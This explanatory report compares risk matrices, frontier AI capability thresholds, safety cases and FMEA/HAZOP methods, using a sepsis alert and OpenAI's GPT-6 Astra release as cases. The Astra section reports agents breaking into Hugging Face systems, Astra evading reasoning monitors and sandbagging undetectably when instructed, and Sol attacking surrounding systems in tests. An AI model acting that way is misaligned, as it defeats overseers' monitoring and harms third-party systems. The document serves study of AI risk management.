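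The example is artificial, but the correlation it relies on is common. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that many situations mix likely, mild risks with unlikely, serious ones. Vatanpour and colleagues add that this is to be expected, because organisations work hardest at preventing the worst outcomes and so make them rarer.

AI risks plausibly follow the same pattern. People may often use a general-purpose model to write slightly more convincing scam emails, and very rarely to help shut down a hospital's network. If the developer concentrates its safeguards on the hospital attacks, severe harm becomes even rarer while the scams continue.

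An assessor who suspects that probability and severity are negatively correlated has reason to distrust the matrix's ranking, but still needs rough figures to know whether it places a catastrophe too high or too low. In Cox's example, the largest risks are in the middle, and the matrix overrates the extremes. With catastrophic AI risks, the rarest event could instead be the largest risk. If every tenfold fall in probability came with a hundredfold rise in the number of people harmed, expected harm would grow tenfold at each step, yet the Australian matrix would rate the rarest event medium at most.

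### Numbers that are only labels

Many organisations replace the words in a matrix with numbers, usually 1 to 5, and multiply them. Krisper objects that multiplication has no meaning on an ordinal scale, because the numbers only stand in for words such as "likely" and "moderate". The same objection applies to the multiplied scores in failure mode and effects analysis. Krisper lists several numbering schemes in use for the same five levels, and the choice of scheme can change the ranking. The table below applies three of these schemes to two risks that are both rated medium on the Australian matrix.

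| Labels, from lowest level to highest | Rare and severe | Possible and minor | Which ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Possible and minor |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a low score is worse) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Rare and severe |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Rare and severe |

Risk matrices in the oil industry use both increasing and decreasing scales, according to a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel that JPT summarises in *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014). The reviewers searched a petroleum engineering database for risk matrices and found 527 papers. They kept those from 2000 onwards that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one, then dropped repeated examples. Of the 30 papers left, five gave the lowest scores to the worst risks and 25 gave them the highest.

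Most of the papers also had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells, meaning unacceptable risk, held smaller risks than some yellow ones. Thomas and colleagues then varied the width of the categories and found that small changes could reorder the risks under most of the scoring arrangements they tried. One matrix they describe has a top category for losses above $20 million, so a loss just over that limit would fall in the same category as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

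The review is good evidence that experienced engineers build faulty matrices and publish them as examples for others to follow. The reviewers examined the matrices but not what happened afterwards, so the review doesn't show how often the faults led a company to a bad decision. They also looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions, and found none.

### A test on infections in donated blood

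Vatanpour and colleagues wanted to know whether Cox's problem would appear with real risks. They chose infections that patients can catch from donated blood, because Canadian public health reports contained estimates of how common each one was. Their list had 12 entries, from HIV and syphilis to mild viruses that most people never notice. Nearly all the frequencies were for blood donors, but for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, they had to use the frequency in the whole population.

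They gave each infection a severity value from 10 to 100,000, based on British National Health Service criteria, and multiplied it by its frequency. They then placed the infections in a matrix and compared their colours with these products. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which easily met Cox's condition.

The matrix nevertheless ranked the real infections correctly, since those rated medium had larger calculated risks than those rated low. Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, was rated medium and had a calculated risk of 90, while the largest calculated risk among infections rated low was 3. There was still range compression, because the low category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

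The researchers needed artificial data to look for rank reversal, because none of the 12 real infections had a high rating and there was a gap in the middle of the frequency range. High ratings were probably absent because blood services had already dealt with such risks. The researchers fitted a curve to the 12 infections and generated four extra points from it. Two of these were rated medium, with values of 0.21 and 0.5. TT virus, a common and mild infection, was rated low despite its higher value, which was 3 from the data and 10 on the fitted curve.

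This result gives modest support to both Cox and people who use matrices. The test was small, with twelve infections in two rating categories. The researchers also judged the severity values themselves, so the "real" risks were only partly based on measurement. Their matrix probably did better because it used logarithmic categories, in which each frequency level is ten times the one below, unlike the Australian likelihood bands.

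### How people read a matrix

Even a well-designed matrix can mislead readers who assume its steps are equal. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested this, based on Britain's National Risk Register. The register's likelihood bands rise fivefold at each step, from under 0.2% to over 25%.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people in the UK saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood most. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with the text 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the growing cells averaged 7.75,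 a small but statistically significant improvement over the text. Most people could read a risk's position correctly and had trouble only with interpreting the distance between two positions.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied the numbers on the axes. Some participants saw the levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The group with labels from 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 out of 18, and the group with labels up to 625 averaged 10.39. The second group could read some answers straight off the axis, but it still scored higher when the researchers excluded those questions.

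Relabelling an axis takes almost no effort, so a gain of nearly three questions is worthwhile, although the better group still got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. The participants were members of the public, few of whom had used a matrix before. Professional risk managers might do better, but many of the people who fill in or approve AI assessments are not risk managers either. Participants also slightly preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, whichever format they saw.

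### Sorting without ranking

Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods, in which the assessor estimates a range for each quantity and a computer combines the ranges. Cox instead advises organisations to use matrices carefully and to explain the judgements built into them. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he accepts that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices entirely, and want the ratings to inform decisions but not determine them.

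Part of the case for keeping matrices rests on the discussion they prompt more than on the ratings. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who accepts many of Cox's criticisms, finds matrices effective for getting timely results from a facilitated workshop. Staff who have to agree on a cell will argue about what could go wrong and how well they are prepared for it, and a good facilitator writes the arguments down. In the sepsis case, a nurse might dispute a rating of "unlikely" because colleagues keep muting the alarm, and that information is more useful than the final rating.

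The other defence is that a matrix can sort risks into broad groups even if it can't rank them. Cox proposed a minimum standard for this, called weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The Australian matrix can meet it if the consequence levels are far enough apart. For example, insignificant could mean less than one person harmed on average, minor one to 10, moderate 10 to 100, major 100 to 1,000 and severe more than 1,000. The smallest high risk would then be an almost certain, moderate one, with an expected harm of $0.91\times10=9.1$ people, which is larger than the largest low risk, a rare, moderate one at just under $0.05\times100=5$ people.

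The medium category has no such guarantee. On the same invented scale, it contains risks with an expected harm close to zero as well as system B, whose expected harm is 1,000. An agency can therefore use the matrix to pick out risks that need little further work, but it shouldn't use a "medium" rating to judge how large a risk is.

This suits the Australian procedure fairly well, since an agency can end its assessment early only if all eight ratings are low. A major or severe consequence never gets a low rating, so systems A and B would both go on to the full assessment. The rank reversal would matter mainly for the extra oversight that a high rating brings. Cox himself doubts that matrices reliably screen out the less serious risks, and his doubt applies here because the Digital Transformation Agency describes its consequence levels only in words, so officers don't have to follow a tenfold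 scale.

A team can also get under the threshold by dividing a risk into pieces. A 20% chance of moderate harm is rated unlikely and moderate, which makes it a medium risk. If the team instead lists ten ways for the harm to happen, each with a 2% chance, each is rated rare and moderate, which makes it a low risk. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard that lists among the limitations of matrices that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. The Australian tool limits this kind of division by fixing eight broad risks in advance, but an assessor who rates scenarios one at a time has no such limit.

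Defined bands and logarithmic scales reduce several of these problems. Three of the five likelihood bands in Britain's register fit inside the Australian "rare" row, so the register would put a 4% chance and a 0.1% chance two rows apart. But its lowest band runs from 0.2% down to zero, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance would share a row with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A designer who wants to distinguish between such events has to add more rows. Vatanpour and colleagues report that water suppliers in Alberta, Canada, go further by scoring frequency and consequence numerically, then using the product to place each risk in the matrix. The colours then can't contradict the calculation, but they can still be wrong if the scores are wrong.

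Some newer methods for AI also use bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace to advanced AI, and has assessors estimate likelihood and severity in bands. How well bands work depends on whether someone has first worked through the possible causes and whether the bands are narrow enough at the extremes.

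### One risk with several possible outcomes

Even with all these repairs, the assessor must choose a single impact level, although the same failure can have very different outcomes. Cox argued that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose an expert thinks an AI failure would have an insignificant outcome with 50% probability, a minor one with 30%, a moderate one with 15%, a major one with 4% and a severe one with 1%. An assessor who rates the most likely outcome would record "possible" and "insignificant", which gives a low rating. An assessor who rates the worst outcome would record "rare" and "severe", which gives a medium rating. Both ratings describe the same beliefs, so the form itself may cause some of the disagreement between assessors.

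MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* does not require this choice. It presents expert assessments of 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts spread their probabilities across five severity levels, once for a baseline scenario and once for a scenario with mitigation. The chart plots each risk in both scenarios by its expected severity and its likelihood of significant harm, and a line connects the two points. Readers can also open the full set of probabilities behind each point, along with comments from the experts.

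The spread of probabilities keeps information that is lost in a single matrix cell. If a safeguard cut the chance of a severe outcome from 1% to 0.1%, the rating on the Australian matrix would stay at medium, but the probabilities would show the tenfold improvement. Adding the probabilities up from the worst level also gives a rough version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. In the invented example, the chance of a major outcome or worse is 5%.

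The points on the chart need to be read more carefully than the probabilities behind them, because severity levels are ordinal and their average can hide a small chance of catastrophe when the harm is most likely to be very small. On a scale from 1 to 5, a risk that is certain to be moderate and one that is equally likely to be insignificant or severe would both average 3. Asking experts for five numbers instead of one doesn't give them more evidence, but it does make them state how likely they think the worst outcome is, which an officer choosing a single cell can leave out.

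## Capability thresholds for frontier models

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually start by setting capability thresholds rather than starting from a likelihood scale. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, that would call for stronger safeguards. The company sets the threshold in advance and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply the safeguards it promised. Companies publish their thresholds and promises in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks.

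### How a developer sets a threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one, the company identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need and calls it a "critical capability level". These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

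Some analysis of causes therefore precedes any test. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind studied several examples of high-impact cyberattacks. Experts estimated what each step costs an attacker and how far foreseeable advances in AI could cut that cost. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to raise expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

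No test measures expected harm directly, so Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. For example, if a test score of 70 would indicate the critical level and scores rise by at most 10 points between full assessments, an alert threshold of 60 would warn the company in time. If models start to improve faster, that margin is too small, and Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the threshold.

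OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help;
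- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's definition describes what a model can do, which testers can check fairly directly. Google's definition is closer to the risk, but someone has to judge how much harm a test result implies.

### From test to release: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI first warned of this on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra met the definition of Critical. Without waiting for a final result, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules.

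OpenAI was also cautious because some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

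OpenAI published the final judgement on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score may mean that a model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that were still unknown. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

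OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automatic monitors that could stop unauthorised activity, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The monitors depend partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules, so the company was relying more on the model's good behaviour while one of its means of checking that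 behaviour got weaker.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did and required some additional time and money. It had much less influence on the release decision, because "sufficiently minimized" has no measurable standard. OpenAI itself wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided that the remaining risk was low enough.

### A screen for one risk source

Capability thresholds are a form of screening, even though the tests take far more skill than a questionnaire. The developer has a fixed list of dangerous abilities, and the test results put a model in a tier that carries set obligations. Each ability on the list is a risk source, so the screen covers the start of the chain that leads to harm. The evidence OpenAI published when it launched Astra bears on the later steps only in part:

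| Evidence | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | What the model can do |
| Refusal of 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its rules, up from 59% for Sol | Whether an attacker could get help |
| No attempts to attack surrounding systems in tests built to tempt it, against 56% of tests for Sol | Whether the model would attack unprompted |
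| Restricted access to advanced cybersecurity functions | How many people could misuse them |
| None | How many would try, whom they would attack and how much damage they would do |

Even the figures in the middle of the table are hard to turn into a likelihood. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.915^{20}$, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will probably fail again, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals. But an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 83% chance. The refusal rate shows that Astra improved on Sol, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

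Risk also depends on the number of users. Astra would have had the same score on ExploitBench whether OpenAI offered the model to 50 vetted researchers or to everyone with an internet connection, but the number of attacks would be very different.

Google DeepMind considers some of these matters after a model has reached a threshold. It treats the threshold test as an assessment of inherent risk, meaning the risk without appropriate safeguards, though the Australian tool uses the term differently. The company then assesses residual risk from how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how likely misuse is and how often similar misuse has happened before. Likelihood is therefore one consideration in a judgement, and the company does not require an estimate of it.

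Google also considers which other models are publicly available. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another may add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release but becomes circular when every developer uses it, because each could cite the others' models and none would be responsible for the risk they had all created. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

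### Why developers begin with capability

The practical case for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model before anyone outside has used it. The likelihood and impact of harm depend on criminals, their targets and other people's defences, which the developer knows far less about. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that capability tests are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

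If a model can't perform a step that an attack requires, it can't contribute that step, however many attackers there are. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning when it accepts the risk of any model that has reached none of its thresholds. A developer who could be certain that a model lacked the capability would not need to estimate likelihood.

A failed capability test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Astra's working attack on a browser showed that it could make one. If it had failed, better prompts, more computing time or additional tools might still have brought out the ability later. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) criticises developers for treating test results as an upper limit on what a model can do, when they are a lower limit. The paper covers frameworks from early 2025 and before. Google's current framework does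 call for tests with suitable tools and extra computing power, which narrows the gap between measured and actual ability but does not close it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers instructed it to. Following such an instruction is very different from deciding to hide an ability, but the finding matters for any method that treats a low score as evidence of safety. OpenAI's rule in August was better suited to this problem because the company tightened security when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, without needing proof that Astra had reached it.

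Caputo and colleagues add that abilities can be "jagged", with a model weak at most parts of a task and unexpectedly strong at one. An attacker may need help with only that part. A threshold that requires the model to carry out a whole attack alone, such as OpenAI's second condition, would miss this help, though a lower threshold might catch it.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for SaferAI, published a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

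The evaluators also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75% there. Copying would help least with analysis and evaluation, where combining the companies' best practices would yield a score of only 39%.

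Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. They tested for dangers already on their lists, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and had no set process for finding others. Measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, were mostly plans for research.

All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk they would accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues want each company to link that limit to two measurable thresholds: a level of danger in the model, and how effective safeguards must be once the model reaches it. A risk model should show why safeguards that effective would keep the remaining risk within the limit. OpenAI's announcements about Astra include the first threshold, a definition of the dangerous ability, but not the second. They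 report a 91.5% refusal rate without giving the minimum rate that would have been enough.

The scores mainly measure whether a company had made written commitments, not how good those commitments were, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The evaluators admit that the scoring involved judgement. Their criteria also follow a risk management framework that some of them had helped to write, so a company that disagreed with the framework could score badly for reasons unrelated to safety. The vague wording of commitments is a problem under any framework, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise to act "as appropriate".

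Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, has since rewritten its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) presented the February 2026 version as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and described flexibility as the new version's basic principle.

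### Tiers based on expected harm

An alternative is to sort models by the harm they would probably do. Under the Oxford proposal, to which three of the evaluators (Campos, Murray and Papadatos) contributed, developers would place each model in a tier such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". Each tier would have safeguards chosen in advance. If no safeguard could bring a model down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it.

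Caputo and colleagues illustrate the limits with percentages. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. Such limits require precise estimates. Few experts could reliably tell an 85% chance of an AI-related harm from a 95% chance, yet the difference would decide whether a company could release its product. Setting the limits further apart or requiring a safety margin would help.

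Under the proposal, where numerical estimates would be too uncertain, developers would write a set of representative scenarios and set tiers according to how much of each scenario had occurred. They would use capability thresholds only if scenarios didn't work either. This reverses current practice, in which capability thresholds come first.

Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity one of the best candidates for numerical tiers, for two reasons. Organisations already report attacks, which gives a baseline, and Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause small harms in weakly protected systems before it causes large ones, so analysts could learn from the small harms. The time for learning may be short, though. OpenAI says it first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and that by August it could not rule out Critical for Astra. That left six months for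 victims to notice attacks, report them and work out what part AI played.

Google moved slightly towards harm-based tiers in April 2026, when it added "tracked capability levels" to its existing system for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of them covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The lower tier gives Google a reason to act earlier, but the company still assigns a model to it by testing what the model can do and judging the consequences.

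Estimating expected harm from test results requires a probabilistic risk model, and developers lack some of the information it needs. The Oxford group suggests that government AI safety institutes could supply estimates of how many capable attackers there are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some developers now publish longer assessments alongside their threshold results. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for Risk Reports with external review. Anthropic reports that an earlier update gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request such a review. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) combines threshold tests with a "holistic" assessment of loss-of-control risk that lists its key assumptions. It also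 examines the company's own work and finds that AI has automated parts of AI research but has not significantly sped up the whole process. This is evidence of a model's effects in actual use, which a benchmark can't provide.

The most developed form of such an argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues describe the types of argument that developers of frontier models usually rely on:

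- inability: the model lacks the dangerous ability;
- control: safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability;
- alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Developers can no longer use the inability argument once a model has passed a threshold. For Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI had to rely on control (refusals, monitors and limited access) and alignment (tests of whether the model respected restrictions). Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, an internal governance body must accept a safety case for it. Models at the lower, tracked levels need only a residual risk assessment.

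A safety case begins with a main claim, which its writers divide into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. For the sepsis alert, the main claim might be that the ward can use it without unacceptable danger to infants. One smaller claim would be that false alarms will stay within three a day, which the hospital could support with past records. Another would be that clinicians will still notice most of the infections the alert misses, which would need observations of how they behave once they have come to rely on it.

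The structure of a safety case helps readers see which claims lack evidence, but they can still miss dangers that its writers never thought of. If nobody had realised that nurses might mute the alarm, the hospital could produce a safety case with good evidence for every statement, and infants would still be in danger. Hazard analysis is meant to find dangers like the muted alarm. Its results then become evidence in the safety case, both for the list of dangers and for the claim that the list is reasonably complete.

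Completeness is also the weak point of safety cases for frontier models. Collman and colleagues examined Anthropic's framework of March 2025, in which the company promised a compelling case that it had left out no threat posing a substantial risk. In the same framework, the company set aside highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood danger should be included with a high estimate of uncertainty rather than left out. They want developers to put a number on the total risk, including dangers nobody has identified, even if the number is a guess.

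Such a number would at least show how confident a developer is, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category does. But engineers could not use it to decide where to look, and a company could choose a low figure as easily as it can now write "acceptable". Reviewers can make more progress by comparing the dangers in the safety case with those a separate team found by analyzing the system itself.

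## Failure modes and guide words

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are two of the older ways to search a system for hazards. In an FMEA, a team lists how each part of a system or step of a process could fail and what would follow. In a HAZOP, the team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each thing the system should do, to imagine how it could go wrong. Reviewers of a safety case can use either method to produce a second list of hazards to compare with the developer's.

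The American military described FMEA in a 1949 procedure, and Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. FMECA, a variant of FMEA, adds a ranking by criticality, but most FMEA teams also rank failures, so the two methods overlap.

### An FMEA of the sepsis alert

A hospital's team might include a doctor, a nurse, a data scientist and someone who maintains the monitors. They first map the process from the sensor on the infant's skin to the doctor's decision. For each step they write down a failure mode, meaning what goes wrong, with its cause, its effect and any existing way of detecting it. They then give three scores from 1 to 10:

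- severity (S), for how bad the effect is;
- occurrence (O), for how often the cause arises;
- detection (D), for how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, so that 10 is the worst score.

Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first:

$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

These three rows use invented scores.

| Part or function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | S | O | D | RPN |
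|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records for retraining the model | A blood-culture result is missing, and the infant counts as healthy | The laboratory system did not send the result | The new model underrates similar infants and misses infections | Yearly check of a sample of records | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Risk score | Scores are too low for the infants now on the ward | The ward has started to admit more extremely preterm infants | Alarms come late or not at all | Quarterly comparison of alarms with confirmed infections | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
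| Alarm | Staff ignore or mute it | Too many false alarms | Treatment starts late | The nurse in charge may notice | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |

The alert doesn't use laboratory results, so a missing result cannot change an infant's current score. But the hospital needs blood cultures to establish which infants had sepsis, so a lost result can lead to a mislabelled training record. In a model that used laboratory values as inputs, a missing result would need a separate row, because it could change an infant's score immediately.

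Evidence from hospitals gives some support to the high detection score for drift. *Validation is not enough* examined clinical AI systems in use, including a sepsis model for which confirmed diagnoses typically arrived 3 to 14 days late. In one recurrent failure, a model kept ranking patients in roughly the right order while its probabilities became wrong. An alarm with a fixed threshold would then go off too often or too rarely, and a check of the ranking alone would miss the problem.

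All three rows end in a missed or late-treated infection, so they have the same severity score, and their order depends on the other two scores. Two sensible people could easily differ by three points on detection, and giving drift a 5 instead of an 8 would lower its RPN to 180 and move it from first place to last.

Hospitals also differ on how high an RPN must be for a failure to count as "high-risk". *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, lists cut-offs of 65, 150 and 212.5, which vary partly because the scoring scales differ. The missing blood culture, at 189, would be above the cut-off of 150 but below 212.5. The study that used 212.5 looked at how a neonatal intensive care unit gave medicines and found 72 failure modes, 30 of them above the cut-off.

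Failure mode and effect analysis takes time that wards often lack. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric care in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Lack of time stopped seven of the others.

### What multiplying the scores does

Suppose that one failure of the alert could kill an infant, but it is rare and staff nearly always catch it (S = 10, O = 2, D = 2). Another is a display that freezes now and then and costs a nurse a few minutes (S = 4, O = 5, D = 5). The RPNs are

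$$10\times2\times2=40 \qquad 4\times5\times5=100$$

so the team would fix the display first. That could even be the right choice if the fatal failure is rare enough, but the RPN can't establish it. The scores are ordinal, so multiplying them is no sounder here than in a risk matrix, and the third score adds another chance for the order to go wrong.

The scale from 1 to 1,000 is also much coarser than it looks. Because each score is a product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10, it can never be a multiple of 11 or 13, and no score falls between 900 and 1,000. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) counts only 120 possible values for the 1,000 combinations of scores, with up to 24 combinations sharing one value. An RPN of 360 is only 36% of the maximum, but 862 of the 1,000 combinations score lower. On the car industry's scales, a dangerous failure without warning and a flaw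 in fit and finish, each affecting about one vehicle in three, can both score 360. They score the same because engineers have a better chance of catching the dangerous failure at the design stage.

Some teams tie the scores to measured frequencies, which makes it easier for two people to agree on them. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from under 0.01% to over 5%, and a detection scale on which the probability that a failure goes undetected runs from under 0.0001 to over 0.2. If each scale has ten points, moving from the bottom to the top of both multiplies the RPN by 100, but it multiplies the chance of an undetected failure by at least a million. A team with figures that good would do better to multiply the probabilities instead of the scores.

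### Putting severity first

The American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with an "Action Priority" of high, medium or low in their joint 2019 handbook. Engineers look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority calls for an improvement or a written explanation of why the existing controls are enough, while a low priority requires neither. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* page lists GM, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook.

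Wheeler proposes a stricter method, in which the team sorts failures by severity and breaks ties by occurrence, then by detection. The table below compares the three approaches.

| S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority | Place in Wheeler's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Low | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium | 5 |

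Action Priority separates failures that share an RPN of 100, but it doesn't always rank the more severe failure higher. The rare fatal failure and the frozen display both get a low priority, while a frequent nuisance with a severity of 2 gets a higher priority than either. The older automotive approach was stricter about the rare fatal failure than the new table is. It required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

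Wheeler's order has the opposite weakness. It would put a severity-10 failure that almost never happens and that staff always catch ahead of a severity-9 failure that happens daily and goes unnoticed. His method suits a team that wants to look at every potentially fatal failure first, but it gives little help with dividing a budget.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, used 10,000 simulated sets of scores to test how replacing the RPN with Action Priority would affect engineers' workload. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, the cut-off for action, while 3,199 had a high Action Priority, including 249 that the RPN cut-off would have missed. The simulation used every score equally often, which real teams don't, so a company should expect a different reduction in workload.

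All three rows for the sepsis alert come out high. The hospital would have to act on each or justify not doing so, and it would no longer matter much whether drift scores 288 or 180.

### HAZOP and the same alert

A HAZOP starts from what a function should do. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide for the German car industry that also covers AI models, describes the steps. A team divides the system into smaller parts, states the intended behaviour of each, and applies guide words to find deviations from that behaviour. For each deviation, the team notes causes, consequences, existing protection and possible improvements.

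For the sepsis alert, one function is to warn the responsible doctor when an infant's risk score crosses the threshold. Four guide words give these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No warning for an infected infant | A sensor has come off, and the screen looks the same as it does for a low score | Staff believe the alert is monitoring the infant |
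| More | Several justified warnings within an hour | An infection is spreading through the ward | One doctor cannot examine every infant in time |
| Late | The doctor sees the warning hours after the score rose | The message went to someone whose shift had ended | Treatment starts late although the model was right |
| Reverse | The alert reassures the doctor about an infected infant | The doctor takes the lack of an alarm as a sign of health | The doctor puts off a blood culture |

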